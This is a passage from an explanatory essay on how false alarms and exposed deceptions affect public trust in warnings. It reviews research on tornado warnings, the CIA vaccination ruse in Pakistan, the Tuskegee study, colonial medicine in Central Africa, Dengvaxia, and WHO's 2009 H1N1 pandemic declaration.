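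The regression relates false alarms to deaths, but nobody recorded whether the people who died had heard a warning, believed it or tried to shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regression did not account for, such as how easily people can reach a basement.

### What people remember and what they do

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 places, conducted between 2008 and 2010 within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning. The researchers asked whether people had taken protective action and how common false alarms were in their area. They then compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio over about three years.

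People greatly underestimated the number of false alarms. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although the official false-alarm ratio in most of the areas was above 50%. After adjusting for other factors, Trainor and colleagues found no significant link between the actual ratio and people's impression of it. People who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer. Trust may therefore affect how people remember a warner's record, as well as depend on it.

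The actual false alarm ratio predicted whether people acted, but their impression of it did not. For each ten-point increase in the official ratio, the odds of taking any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by 39%. The 18% drop means that if 70 in 100 people would act in one county, about 66 would act in a county where the ratio was ten points higher.

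Someone who has gone down to the basement for nothing several times may stop going without ever counting the false alarms, which could explain how people respond to a ratio they did not perceive. But the finding is less secure than one would expect from a sample of 804, because the official ratio could take only 17 different values and six of the places were in Oklahoma. Anything else that differed between these places could have produced the pattern. The ratio also included the year of the event itself, so a false alarm would raise a county's ratio while giving its residents no visible tornado to shelter from. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge considerable caution.

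Their interviewers also asked people to define a false alarm. The most common answer (41%) was a reasonable prediction that didn't come true. But 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of these people accused forecasters of lying, so even a weather service faces some suspicion. How people defined a false alarm did not significantly predict whether they acted, though the interviewers did not ask directly about forecasters' motives.

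In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to take protective action in a hypothetical tornado. A service that avoids false alarms by missing more tornadoes may therefore gain little trust.

### The surveys that found no effect

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, looked for the same pattern in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. In 2016, they ran four online surveys with 4,162 participants in total. On average, participants estimated that 39% of the warnings in their area were false, but the true average was about 87%. Three in ten participants lived in counties where no observed tornado had followed any warning in five years.

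Lim and colleagues found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert. The sample was large enough for this to be informative. By the published margins of error, a ten-point increase in the ratio could have reduced the odds of acting by at most about 6%, compared with the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found. Lim and colleagues also controlled for the state people lived in, which would explain why the earlier effect disappeared if it came mostly from differences between states, such as Oklahomans' long experience of tornadoes.

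People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having acted. The odds were about 8% higher for each ten-point increase in their estimate. This might mean that false alarms keep people alert, but the cause could also run the other way, because people who take shelter at every warning may notice more false alarms than people who ignore warnings.

Participants mostly described false alarms as a relief. On a five-point scale, they rated their relief 1.6 points higher after a false alarm than during a warning, while their anger did not change significantly. Fifty-eight percent said false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they became more likely to second-guess future warnings. More than half said they would look for more information before deciding what to do.

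Waiting to confirm a warning can be dangerous when there is little time. In Carnation, a town in Washington State where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now panic but wait to find out whether the alarm was real. She still partly believes the siren, and a survey that measured only whether she would act might record no cry-wolf effect, even though the delay could kill her.

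### Why the findings conflict

The studies measured different things on both sides of the comparison.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result of more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio | Action within the past few weeks | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's impression | Action within the past few weeks | No clear effect |
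| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived errors | Trust and intended action | Less of both |
| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio | Remembered action | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | People's impression | Remembered action | Slightly more action |

Official false-alarm ratios and people's impressions of how often false alarms occur are almost unrelated, so studying one reveals little about the other. Forecasters and residents also count false alarms differently. If a tornado touches down in the next town, forecasters can officially count the warning as correct, while a family that sheltered and saw nothing may think of it as either a false alarm or a lucky escape.

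Suppose that a typical warning covers 10,000 homes and that a tornado damages 100 of them. If the false alarm ratio is 70%, any given home suffers damage after 0.3% of warnings. Cutting the ratio to 60% raises this to 0.4%. Nobody could notice this difference from their own experience, so people must judge forecasters largely by what they see on the news and hear from neighbours.

Residents may not know which warnings were meant for them. *Thinking Outside the Polygon* reports on a survey of Oklahomans after two storm systems in 2016. Respondents surprisingly often believed they had received a warning that forecasters had issued only for another area. If any of those warnings were false alarms, they would appear in the other area's official record.

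Residents may also remember an accurate coastal storm warning as a false alarm if their own street stayed dry. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave about 10 metres high. Damage on land depends on the tide and the shape of the coast as well as wave height, so it can vary greatly from one place to the next.

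People may also act differently from how they intend to. It is easy to tell an interviewer that you would shelter from an imaginary tornado, but real sheltering may mean waking the children at 3 a.m. Memories of past warnings can also be inaccurate. Trainor's team called people within weeks, while Lim and colleagues relied on recollections of earlier storms. The casualty figures don't depend on stated intentions or memory, but they don't measure what people believed.

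Reviewers have also reached different conclusions. Trainor and colleagues wrote in 2015 that much of the earlier research on hazards suggested no cry-wolf effect, but the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) states that warnings are less effective at prompting early action for hazards with a high false alarm ratio. The evidence suggests that false alarms can weaken responses to weather warnings, but that the effect is usually modest and depends on how people interpret the false alarm.

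### Sixty nights of road salt

An experiment can control how many warnings are false. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc's dissertation describes the design and results in detail.

The game lasted 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Every night, students saw a temperature forecast, and most also got advice from a computer. Depending on the group, the computer recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the advised groups also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage.

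The table shows the record of each version of the advice and the average expected cost of students' decisions. Expected cost is based on the chance of freezing each night rather than the actual weather, so it measures students' judgement without the effect of luck.

| Computer advises salting at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | False alarm ratio | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and percentage |
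|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who got the most false alarms and no percentages had an average cost of $1,084, the same as a group that got no advice. Following the computer's advice every night would have cut that to about $963, so they were wrong to disregard it as much as they did, even though it was overcautious. False alarms don't explain the whole mistake, because many students seemed reluctant to pay for salt in any case. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, less than either group averaged.

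Lowering the ratio from 64% to 60% made no clear difference to students' decisions, their trust or how closely they followed the advice. Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect. But across the full range, students followed the 10% advice less closely than the 20% or 30% advice, as they would if there were a cry-wolf effect. They also followed the 40% advice less closely, probably because it missed so many freezing nights, although they reported trusting it as much as any other version.

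Showing the percentage helped more than reducing false alarms. Showing it with the 20% advice cut the cost by $59 a night and made students follow the advice more closely. A forecast of a 25% chance of freezing can't be wrong in the way that "salt tonight" can, because the forecaster has already said that the roads will probably stay clear. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly says that compliance with volcano alerts falls most when people treat them as yes-or-no predictions. The authors suggest presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, much as fire-danger ratings do.

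The order of errors may also matter. In an earlier version of the game, students followed the advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. LeClerc found that when the less accurate forecasts came first, students did not regain their trust once accuracy improved. Early errors may therefore damage trust most in new warning systems, at least among people with no other experience of them.

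### Warnings of rare or unprecedented harm

People have more evidence for judging tornado warnings than for judging warnings of a new danger. The counties in Lim's surveys averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and even people whose own county had only false alarms could see real tornado damage on television. If nobody has ever seen the harm from a new danger, every past warning about it looks false.

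Tornado warnings are also short and easy to obey. People may feel relieved after half an hour in a basement but are less likely to feel grateful after months away from an evacuated town. The forgiving attitude that Lim and colleagues found may therefore not extend to warnings that demand large sacrifices. It may also depend on people believing the forecasters were honest, since a false alarm is stronger evidence against a source they already suspect.

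A sensible warner must also raise more false alarms when the harm is worse. In the salt game, the loss was five times the cost of protection, so a 20% chance of loss justified acting. If the loss were 1,000 times the cost, a 0.1% chance would justify acting, and 999 in every 1,000 warnings issued at that probability would be false. A warner could reduce that share to the level seen in tornado warnings only by staying silent about risks that justified action.

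Stating the probability helped with ordinary frost but may backfire in these cases. In another of LeClerc's experiments, 286 students played a version of the game with one night when the temperature might plunge to 0°F (−18°C). A special salt treatment protected against the plunge and was worth buying if the chance of one was at least 17%. Some students saw only the forecast temperature. Others also saw the chance of a plunge, or how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. The table shows the share who bought the treatment.

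| Chance of a plunge | Worth treating? | Forecast only | With the chance | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | Yes | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | Yes | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | Yes | 83% | 29% | 91% |

When the chance was 24%, fewer than one in five students who saw that figure bought the treatment, compared with about three-quarters of those who saw only a forecast of 3°F. Nearly everyone who was told that the odds were 9.5 times greater than usual bought it. But the comparison also led 41% to buy the treatment when the risk was too low to justify it. Each student made this decision only once, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to the same wording after several false alarms.

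## What people did after a health authority or vaccine maker lost their trust

Some health programs have given people much better reasons for distrust than a false tornado warning, which most people who took shelter assume was an honest mistake. In Pakistan in 2011, the CIA used a vaccination campaign as cover for spying. In Alabama, US government doctors spent forty years deceiving men with syphilis about their treatment. Because such events exposed some people and not others, researchers can use them as *natural experiments* and compare how the two groups behaved afterwards.

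### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In 2010, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad. To confirm this, it wanted DNA from the children who lived there, to compare with his dead sister's. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them the real purpose. In March 2011, they began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor part of the city, then moved to the suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they obtained the DNA. US forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July.

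The Pakistani Taliban had long opposed vaccination, and now they could cite a real case. In June 2012, they issued a religious edict saying that polio vaccinators could be spies, as Afridi had been. They also claimed that the vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims, but nothing about the ruse supported that claim.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured the effect on child vaccination by comparing children by birth date and home district. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so parents of a child born in 2010 had usually decided before the news broke, while parents of a child born after July 2011 decided afterwards. As a measure of each district's sympathy for the Taliban, it used the vote share of a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election. The coalition won only 3% nationally but more than 20% in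 some districts.

They then compared how vaccination changed from older to younger children in districts with different levels of Islamist support. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that changed equally across the country, such as economic growth, and anything constant within a district, such as climate. The table shows the extra fall in first doses for each standard deviation of Islamist support.

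| Vaccine | Children with a recorded first dose | Extra fall | Fall as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |

Vaccination fell by between 23% and 39% in districts with high Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to districts with low support (the 10th percentile). Before the disclosure, vaccination had followed similar trends in both kinds of district.

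These figures can't show how much the ruse reduced vaccination across Pakistan, because the method can't detect a fall that was the same everywhere. But in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination at each age looked much the same before and after the news, so a large nationwide fall seems unlikely.

The figures also count a dose only if the interviewer could see it on the child's vaccination card, and the true rates were much higher. Only 3.6% of parents said their child had received no polio vaccine, and that share was even lower in the survey after the disclosure. Parents may have hidden refusals, or their children may have received drops in door-to-door campaigns that weren't recorded on cards. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no sign that families in Islamist districts had become less likely to hold a card, so vaccination probably did fall. But children may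 have lost less protection than the table suggests.

Polio cases showed a similar pattern. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more cases per district per year after the disclosure, almost as many as the average district had in total (0.9). That estimate uses only four years of data and treats all of 2011 as coming after the disclosure.

### What the deception proved and what people believed

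The ruse was evidence that a vaccinator might be a spy, but not that vaccines were harmful. As far as anyone knows, Afridi's team gave children a safe one. Polio vaccination fell by 7.3 points for girls and 4.5 for boys, and the gap was similar for the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Parents who feared only spies would have had no reason to treat sons and daughters differently. The sterilisation rumour was mostly about girls, so it probably explains part of the decline.

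Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found that vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and traditional gatherings for news. If the facts alone had put parents off, it should have fallen most where people read newspapers and watched television, because Pakistan's mainstream media covered the ruse widely, though they generally defended vaccines. This evidence is weaker, because the survey of news habits took place in 2013, by which time the events may have changed whom people trusted.

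People seem to have found false accusations more believable after an earlier one turned out to be true. Likewise, if the columnist is proved right about the heater firm's profitable recall, readers may also believe a later false claim that the firm's cables give off poisonous fumes.

Parents' own reluctance is the most likely cause of the fall in vaccination. Violence against vaccinators is a less likely explanation, because the killings began in July 2012, when the youngest children in the main sample were being born. The number of vaccination drives did not fall more in Islamist districts, and armed conflict involving the Taliban did not account for the results. Pakistan's health service lost parents' cooperation after the CIA deceived them, even though the service had not known about the operation.

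### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, to learn the effects of untreated syphilis. About two-thirds of them had the disease. Staff told the men they had "bad blood" and let them think the blood tests and spinal taps were part of their care. Doctors withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The study ended after the Associated Press reporter Jean Heller exposed it, and by then most of the men had died.

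Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tested whether the news kept other Black men away from doctors. They reasoned that people would react more strongly if they resembled the victims, so they made three comparisons at once:

- people before and after 1972
- Black men and either white men or Black women
- people living nearer to Tuskegee and farther from it

Each comparison helps rule out a different explanation. If clinics near Tuskegee had become worse for all Black patients, Black women would have made fewer visits too. If the cause had been something affecting Black men nationwide, distance from Tuskegee would not have mattered.

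The study covered people aged 45 to 74, who benefit most from routine care. For each standard deviation of closeness to Tuskegee, Black men had 1.3 fewer contacts with doctors per year relative to white men and about 1.0 fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20% to 30%. They were also less likely to be admitted to hospital but stayed longer when they were, which is consistent with waiting until they were more seriously ill. These declines were concentrated among men with less education and income, who had more in common with the victims.

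Black men's death rates rose by about 4% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women for the same difference in distance. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure had reduced the life expectancy of 45-year-old Black men by up to 1.4 years, about a third of the gap between Black and white men in 1980. In the version published in 2018, the loss was up to 1.5 years.

The link to distrust is less direct. In a 1998 survey, Black men living closer to Tuskegee were more suspicious of doctors, even after accounting for how much they trusted others in general. But no comparable survey from before 1972, when the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed, shows whether men living nearby were already more suspicious. The data on doctor visits began in 1969, leaving little time to establish a trend before the exposure.

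As a check, the researchers repeated their analysis, treating each of the other places in the data as if it were Tuskegee. The effects for Tuskegee itself were larger than 92% to 98% of the effects for the other places. Tuskegee therefore stands out, but up to 8% of places with no such scandal had an effect at least as large.

The economist Robert Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have created mistrust, but argues that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods. He reanalysed the data and found no credible evidence of a rise in Black men's deaths. His conclusion concerns mortality, but the finding on doctor visits depends on the same three-way comparison, so a flaw in that comparison would weaken both findings.

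Older Black men in the South also had reasons to distrust doctors that were unrelated to Tuskegee. In April 1966, six years before the disclosure, three-quarters of Southern hospitals still had separate wings for Black and white patients. The before-and-after comparison accounts for existing distrust, but the news may have mattered mainly because it confirmed what these men knew from experience.

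Greater fear of doctors also does not always lead people to refuse. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a survey by Ralph Katz and colleagues that tested the common assumption that Black Americans avoid medical research because of Tuskegee. Black respondents were more afraid than white respondents of being used as guinea pigs, but just as willing to take part in research. This was a questionnaire, though, and agreeing to a hypothetical study is easier than turning up for a real one.

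### Forced injections in Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French military doctors toured villages in Cameroon and what are now the Central African Republic, Chad, the Republic of Congo and Gabon to fight sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by the tsetse fly. They examined millions of people, often at gunpoint, and injected them with dangerous drugs. One of these, atoxyl, partly or completely blinded up to 20% of patients. A later one, Lomidine, sometimes caused gangrene and death, and turned out not to prevent the disease. Doctors thought it too risky to give to Europeans.

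Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, digitised thirty years of military records to count how often the teams had visited each area, then compared the counts with household surveys from 1994 to 2014. Most of these surveys had offered people a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV, and the researchers took refusal as a sign of distrust in medicine. People might also have refused because they feared the result, but the pattern was the same for anaemia alone, which is a much less frightening diagnosis than HIV.

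Areas that the teams visited often may already have differed from other areas, so Lowes and Montero focused on differences in visits that came from the soil. Farmers who grow cassava soak the roots near water, where tsetse flies live, and they clear less of the bush that shelters the flies. Areas where the soil suited cassava better than millet therefore had more sleeping sickness and received more visits. If the soil has no other influence on whether people accept a blood test today, these differences in visits should show the effect of the campaigns.

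| Outcome | Average | Change after 15 years of visits, direct comparison | Change after 15 years of visits, using soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nine recommended vaccine doses that children had received | 53.2% | −5.8 points | −12.5 points |
| People refusing a blood test | 4.8% | +5.4 points | +8.2 points |

Cameroon provided a test of the assumption about soil, because Britain governed a strip of the country after the First World War and ran no such campaigns there. Within 50 kilometres of the old border, soil predicted vaccination and refusals on the French side but not on the British side.

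The soil-based estimates are still rough. The one for vaccination has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it does not exclude zero. The one for refusals is clearly above zero but too large to be right on average, because it implies that the campaigns added nearly seven points to the refusal rate at the typical level of exposure, when fewer than 5% of people refused at all. The simple difference near the border, where 6.2% refused on the French side and 2.8% on the British side, may be a better guide to the size of the effect.

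Villagers who hid from the injections in the 1940s would have been acting sensibly, but their grandchildren may be applying the same lesson to vaccines that work.

### How long distrust lasted and how far it spread

The effect in Pakistan began to fade within about a year. Vaccination rates fell less among children born after mid-2012 than among those born just after the disclosure. Around that time, vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and carrying rulings that vaccines were safe and permitted in Islam. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this may have helped, but they did not test it. The effect may instead have faded because parents heard less about Afridi.

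In Central Africa, people were still refusing blood tests at higher rates more than fifty years after the campaigns ended. Most were too young to have met the mobile teams, so they must have learned the distrust from others. In Cameroon, the Eton people have a song about policemen beating villagers and injections that hurt too much. Lowes and Montero found that refusals there depended about twice as much on how often the teams had visited a person's own ethnic group as on how often they had visited the neighbours' groups. This fits the idea that parents pass distrust to their children, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

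Tuskegee falls between these cases. The study of deaths used records up to 1988, and the difference in trust was visible in 1998, but Alsan and Wanamaker say that lasting effects are hard to establish. The harm was much greater in Alabama and Central Africa than in Abbottabad, and continued for decades. This may explain why distrust lasted longer in those two places, but three cases are too few to tell.

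In each place, distrust reached people who had not been deceived or injected. Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman call this "peripheral trauma" in *The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, meaning harm to members of a group who were not targeted themselves.

The distrust also spread to other kinds of health care. After the disclosure in Pakistan, parents in districts with more Islamist support became less likely to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor and more likely to use a spiritual healer, homeopath or chemist. The use of traditional birth attendants rose by 3.8 points for each standard deviation of Islamist support, although the number of births in health facilities did not change. In Cameroon and Gabon, people in areas with more colonial visits were more likely to have had no contact with a clinic in the past year, even though clinics were just as easy to reach.

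The distrust seems not to have spread beyond medicine. Lowes and Montero found no effect of the colonial campaigns on trust in neighbours, police, courts or local government. In the 215 World Bank project ratings they examined, health projects in areas with an average number of colonial visits scored about one grade lower, "moderately unsatisfactory" instead of "moderately satisfactory", while other projects did not score lower. This suggests that owners who felt cheated over the heater recall might come to doubt safety notices from other appliance makers, but not from their bank.

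### Dengvaxia: a company warns about its own vaccine

Journalists exposed the deceptions in Pakistan and Alabama, but in the Philippines a vaccine maker issued the warning itself. The government had begun giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine from the French company Sanofi Pasteur, in April 2016. More than 800,000 had received it by 29 November 2017, when Sanofi announced what long-term trial data had shown. The vaccine protected people who had already had dengue, but those who had not could become more seriously ill if they caught it later. The government suspended the programme within days.

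The announcement was a safety measure, but it also went against Sanofi's interests because it was bound to reduce sales. The experiments on speakers who argue against their own interests suggest that people would find it credible, and they apparently did believe that the vaccine was dangerous. But admitting a danger also raises the question of what the company knew earlier, and the dengue researcher Scott Halstead had warned of this risk in 2016. Politicians accused the previous government of rushing the programme to win votes in that year's election, and the Public Attorney's Office blamed the vaccine for children's deaths, based on autopsies that medical experts disputed.

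The risk was much smaller than the public feared. The World Health Organization estimated that over five years, the vaccine would cause about two extra cases of severe dengue per 1,000 children who had never been infected, and prevent about four per 1,000 children who had. Most Filipino children of that age had already had dengue, so the programme probably prevented more severe cases than it caused. This did little to reassure parents who didn't know whether their own child had been infected before.

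*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Heidi Larson and colleagues, 2018) compared surveys of about 1,500 people taken before and after the announcement.

| Respondents who strongly agreed that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% |

The questions were about vaccines in general, so distrust had spread well beyond Dengvaxia. The table may exaggerate the change, because someone who moved from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as a loss but might still vaccinate a child. The survey had no comparison country, so it can't separate the effect of the scare from the effects of anything else that happened in those three years.

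Evidence on behaviour is less precise. Health officials reported that parents were refusing other vaccines and even deworming tablets at schools. Officials also partly blamed the scare for a large measles outbreak in 2019. But measles vaccination had been declining for several years before Sanofi's announcement, and nobody has shown how much of the outbreak the scare caused.

The loss of confidence does not mean that Sanofi should have kept quiet. Without the announcement, more children who had never had dengue would have received the vaccine, and an outsider might later have discovered both the danger to them and proof that the company had concealed it. The Filipino public had no way to compare Sanofi's disclosure with that alternative.

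### A widely doubted warning about paracetamol

On 22 September 2025, President Donald Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., advised pregnant women to avoid paracetamol, sold in the United States as Tylenol, because of a possible link to autism. The evidence for the link was weak. A 2024 study of about 2.5 million Swedish children had found no connection in comparisons between siblings, and the main American organisation of obstetricians continued to recommend the drug.

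KFF, a health policy research organisation, polled Americans later that month and found that 77% had heard the claim. Only 4% thought it definitely true, while 30% thought it probably true, 30% probably false and 35% definitely false. Most Republicans (56%) leaned towards believing it, while 86% of Democrats leaned against. This suggests that people judged the warning partly by what they thought of the politicians giving it, although the poll did not ask about motives. Some may have suspected a political purpose, but nobody had exposed a deception like the one at Tuskegee.

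Even so, behaviour seems to have changed. Jeremy Faust, Michael Barnett and colleagues reported in The Lancet in 2026 that American emergency departments ordered about 10% less paracetamol for pregnant patients in the months after the announcement than would be expected from earlier trends. Doctors place these orders, so the fall may reflect their caution as well as their patients' wishes. The figure also excludes tablets women take at home, which account for most use.

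A fall of this size could have come entirely from the third of Americans who thought the claim at least probably true. Women who thought it probably false may have changed their behaviour too. A woman with a mild headache who thinks there is a 5% chance of harm to her child may skip a tablet as an easy precaution, much as an owner who thinks there is a 13% chance that a heater's cable is dangerous may unplug it. The choice is harder with a high fever, because leaving it untreated can itself endanger a pregnancy.

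Pakistani parents who doubted the vaccinators did not get their children vaccinated, while some pregnant Americans may have followed a warning they doubted. Both responses meant going without a medicine. A health authority that has lost trust may therefore find it easier to frighten people away from a treatment than to persuade them to accept one. Testing this would require data on what the same people believed and what they then took, and neither the poll nor the hospital data included both.

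## Pandemic planning and drug safety: commercial motives alleged and shown

The deceptions in Pakistan and Alabama were beyond dispute once journalists exposed them. Commercial motives are harder to prove, because a company that profits from a safety action usually also has a safety argument for it. Researchers can use inquiries, regulators' decisions and court settlements to check separately whether a source stood to gain, whether the gain influenced its decision and whether the danger was real.

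### The declaration of a flu pandemic in 2009

In the spring of 2009, a new strain of H1N1 flu, known as swine flu, spread from Mexico to several countries within days. On 11 June, Margaret Chan, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared a pandemic and raised the alert to Phase 6, the highest level. This brought into force contracts that some governments had already signed with vaccine makers. Most cases turned out to be mild, and a year later governments were trying to get out of vaccine contracts and had warehouses full of unused antiviral drugs.

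*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reports on a joint investigation by the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Its best-documented case dates from 2004, when WHO published guidelines telling countries that wanted antivirals for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden, the flu expert who wrote that advice, confirmed that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The experts who wrote the sections on vaccines and on pandemic flu had also had paid ties to drug companies. Hayden said that experts had filled in WHO's forms for declaring interests, but WHO did not publish the declarations with the guidelines and refused to release them to the journalists.

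In 2009, WHO took advice from an Emergency Committee of 16 people and named only its chair, saying secrecy protected the others from outside influence. The journalists identified three more members. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees that year from GlaxoSmithKline, which made both a flu vaccine and an antiviral. The journalists also reported that in early May 2009, a month before it declared a pandemic, WHO had removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its description of a pandemic.

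This was good evidence that some advisers had commercial interests and that WHO had kept them from the public, but it did not show that a fee had changed anyone's advice. A BMJ editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, seemed to treat the advisers' ties as proof that commercial interests had influenced WHO's key decisions. But the payments to Hayden concerned advice on antivirals written five years before the declaration, and the known payment to a member of the 2009 committee was small.

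Politicians reached similar conclusions. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, criticised the decisions as secretive and said they had distorted public health priorities. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010) reports that a resolution calling for more transparency passed with 60 of the 62 votes cast. The vote shows that the suspicion was widespread, but it is not evidence of what happened inside WHO.

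Chan denied the charge in a letter, saying that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second" (quoted in Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Honest and dishonest officials would both say this, so the denial should hardly change a listener's mind.

Professor Ferguson, a member of the Emergency Committee, offered a more specific defence in Scrip's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*. He said members' commercial interests were not relevant because the committee had advised on the stage the pandemic had reached and never on drugs or vaccines. But moving to Phase 6 triggered the vaccine contracts whether or not the committee discussed vaccines.

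### What the independent review found

WHO had meanwhile appointed a committee of outside experts to review its response, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. The committee interviewed WHO's staff, advisers and critics, as well as drug companies, and had full access to internal documents. WHO published the committee's conclusions in *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011).

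The committee largely agreed with the journalists about disclosure. It criticised WHO for keeping the Emergency Committee's membership secret and for handling conflicts of interest too slowly. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts, but WHO thought none serious enough to exclude them. WHO did not publish this until 10 August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. The committee thought the secrecy had led people to suspect that WHO had something to hide.

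It took a more lenient view of the changed description. WHO's official definition of a pandemic had depended only on how far a disease spread, and the phrase about enormous numbers of deaths came from a separate online document that contradicted it. WHO corrected that document without notice or explanation, which made an attempt at consistency look like a secret change to the rules.

The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decision to declare Phase 6. It also concluded that WHO had delayed the declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several parts of the world. An adviser who wanted to trigger vaccine contracts would have had reason to press for an earlier declaration.

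The early evidence was alarming enough to explain the decision without any commercial motive. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009, advisers to the US president said that 30,000 to 90,000 Americans could die. The middle of that range was about five times the eventual estimate of deaths. But the people who died were unusually young, and working-age adults were 12 times as likely to die as in a typical flu season.

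A review that finds no evidence of commercial pressure should reduce suspicion without settling the matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener thought there was a 30% chance that such pressure had affected the declaration, and that an inquiry like this would find evidence of it half the time if it existed. If the inquiry finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 18%.

Whether a review finds evidence depends partly on how independent its reviewers are. Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of the 29 reviewers were on the list of experts from which WHO chose its emergency advisers, and that one was the Emergency Committee's chair, John Mackenzie. The final report lists Mackenzie among the members who had to resign during the review. He later gave evidence to the review.

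The antiviral Tamiflu may have been less useful than its supporters thought. Hayden had also been a main author of a Roche-sponsored study claiming that it cut hospital admissions by 60%. In 2014, reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, examined Roche's full trial reports and found no clear reduction in admissions. The advice on antivirals therefore involved both undisclosed interests and weak evidence, but this does not prove that one caused the other.

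### Whether people believed later health warnings less

The evidence that the 2009 pandemic damaged trust is reasonably strong, but nobody has separated the effect of suspected motives from that of other causes. In France, Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues reported in 2013 that the share of adults with unfavourable views of vaccination rose from 8.5% in 2005 to 38.2% in 2010. Most interviews for the second survey took place before the BMJ investigation appeared in June 2010, so it cannot explain most of the change. Earlier rumours about drug companies may have contributed, but so may the mildness of most cases and worries about a hastily produced vaccine.

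The fall in trust in WHO in the Swiss survey mentioned earlier is also hard to attribute to suspected motives, because by then people knew the outbreak had been less deadly than experts feared.

The controversy may also have made WHO less willing to issue warnings. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. Like the honest adviser in Morris's model, officials who remembered the accusations of 2009 may have been reluctant to seem alarmist again. But WHO's budget had also been cut, and officials knew that a declaration could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. Nobody has shown how much the memory of 2009 contributed to the delay.

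### Why Reckitt withdrew its Suboxone tablets

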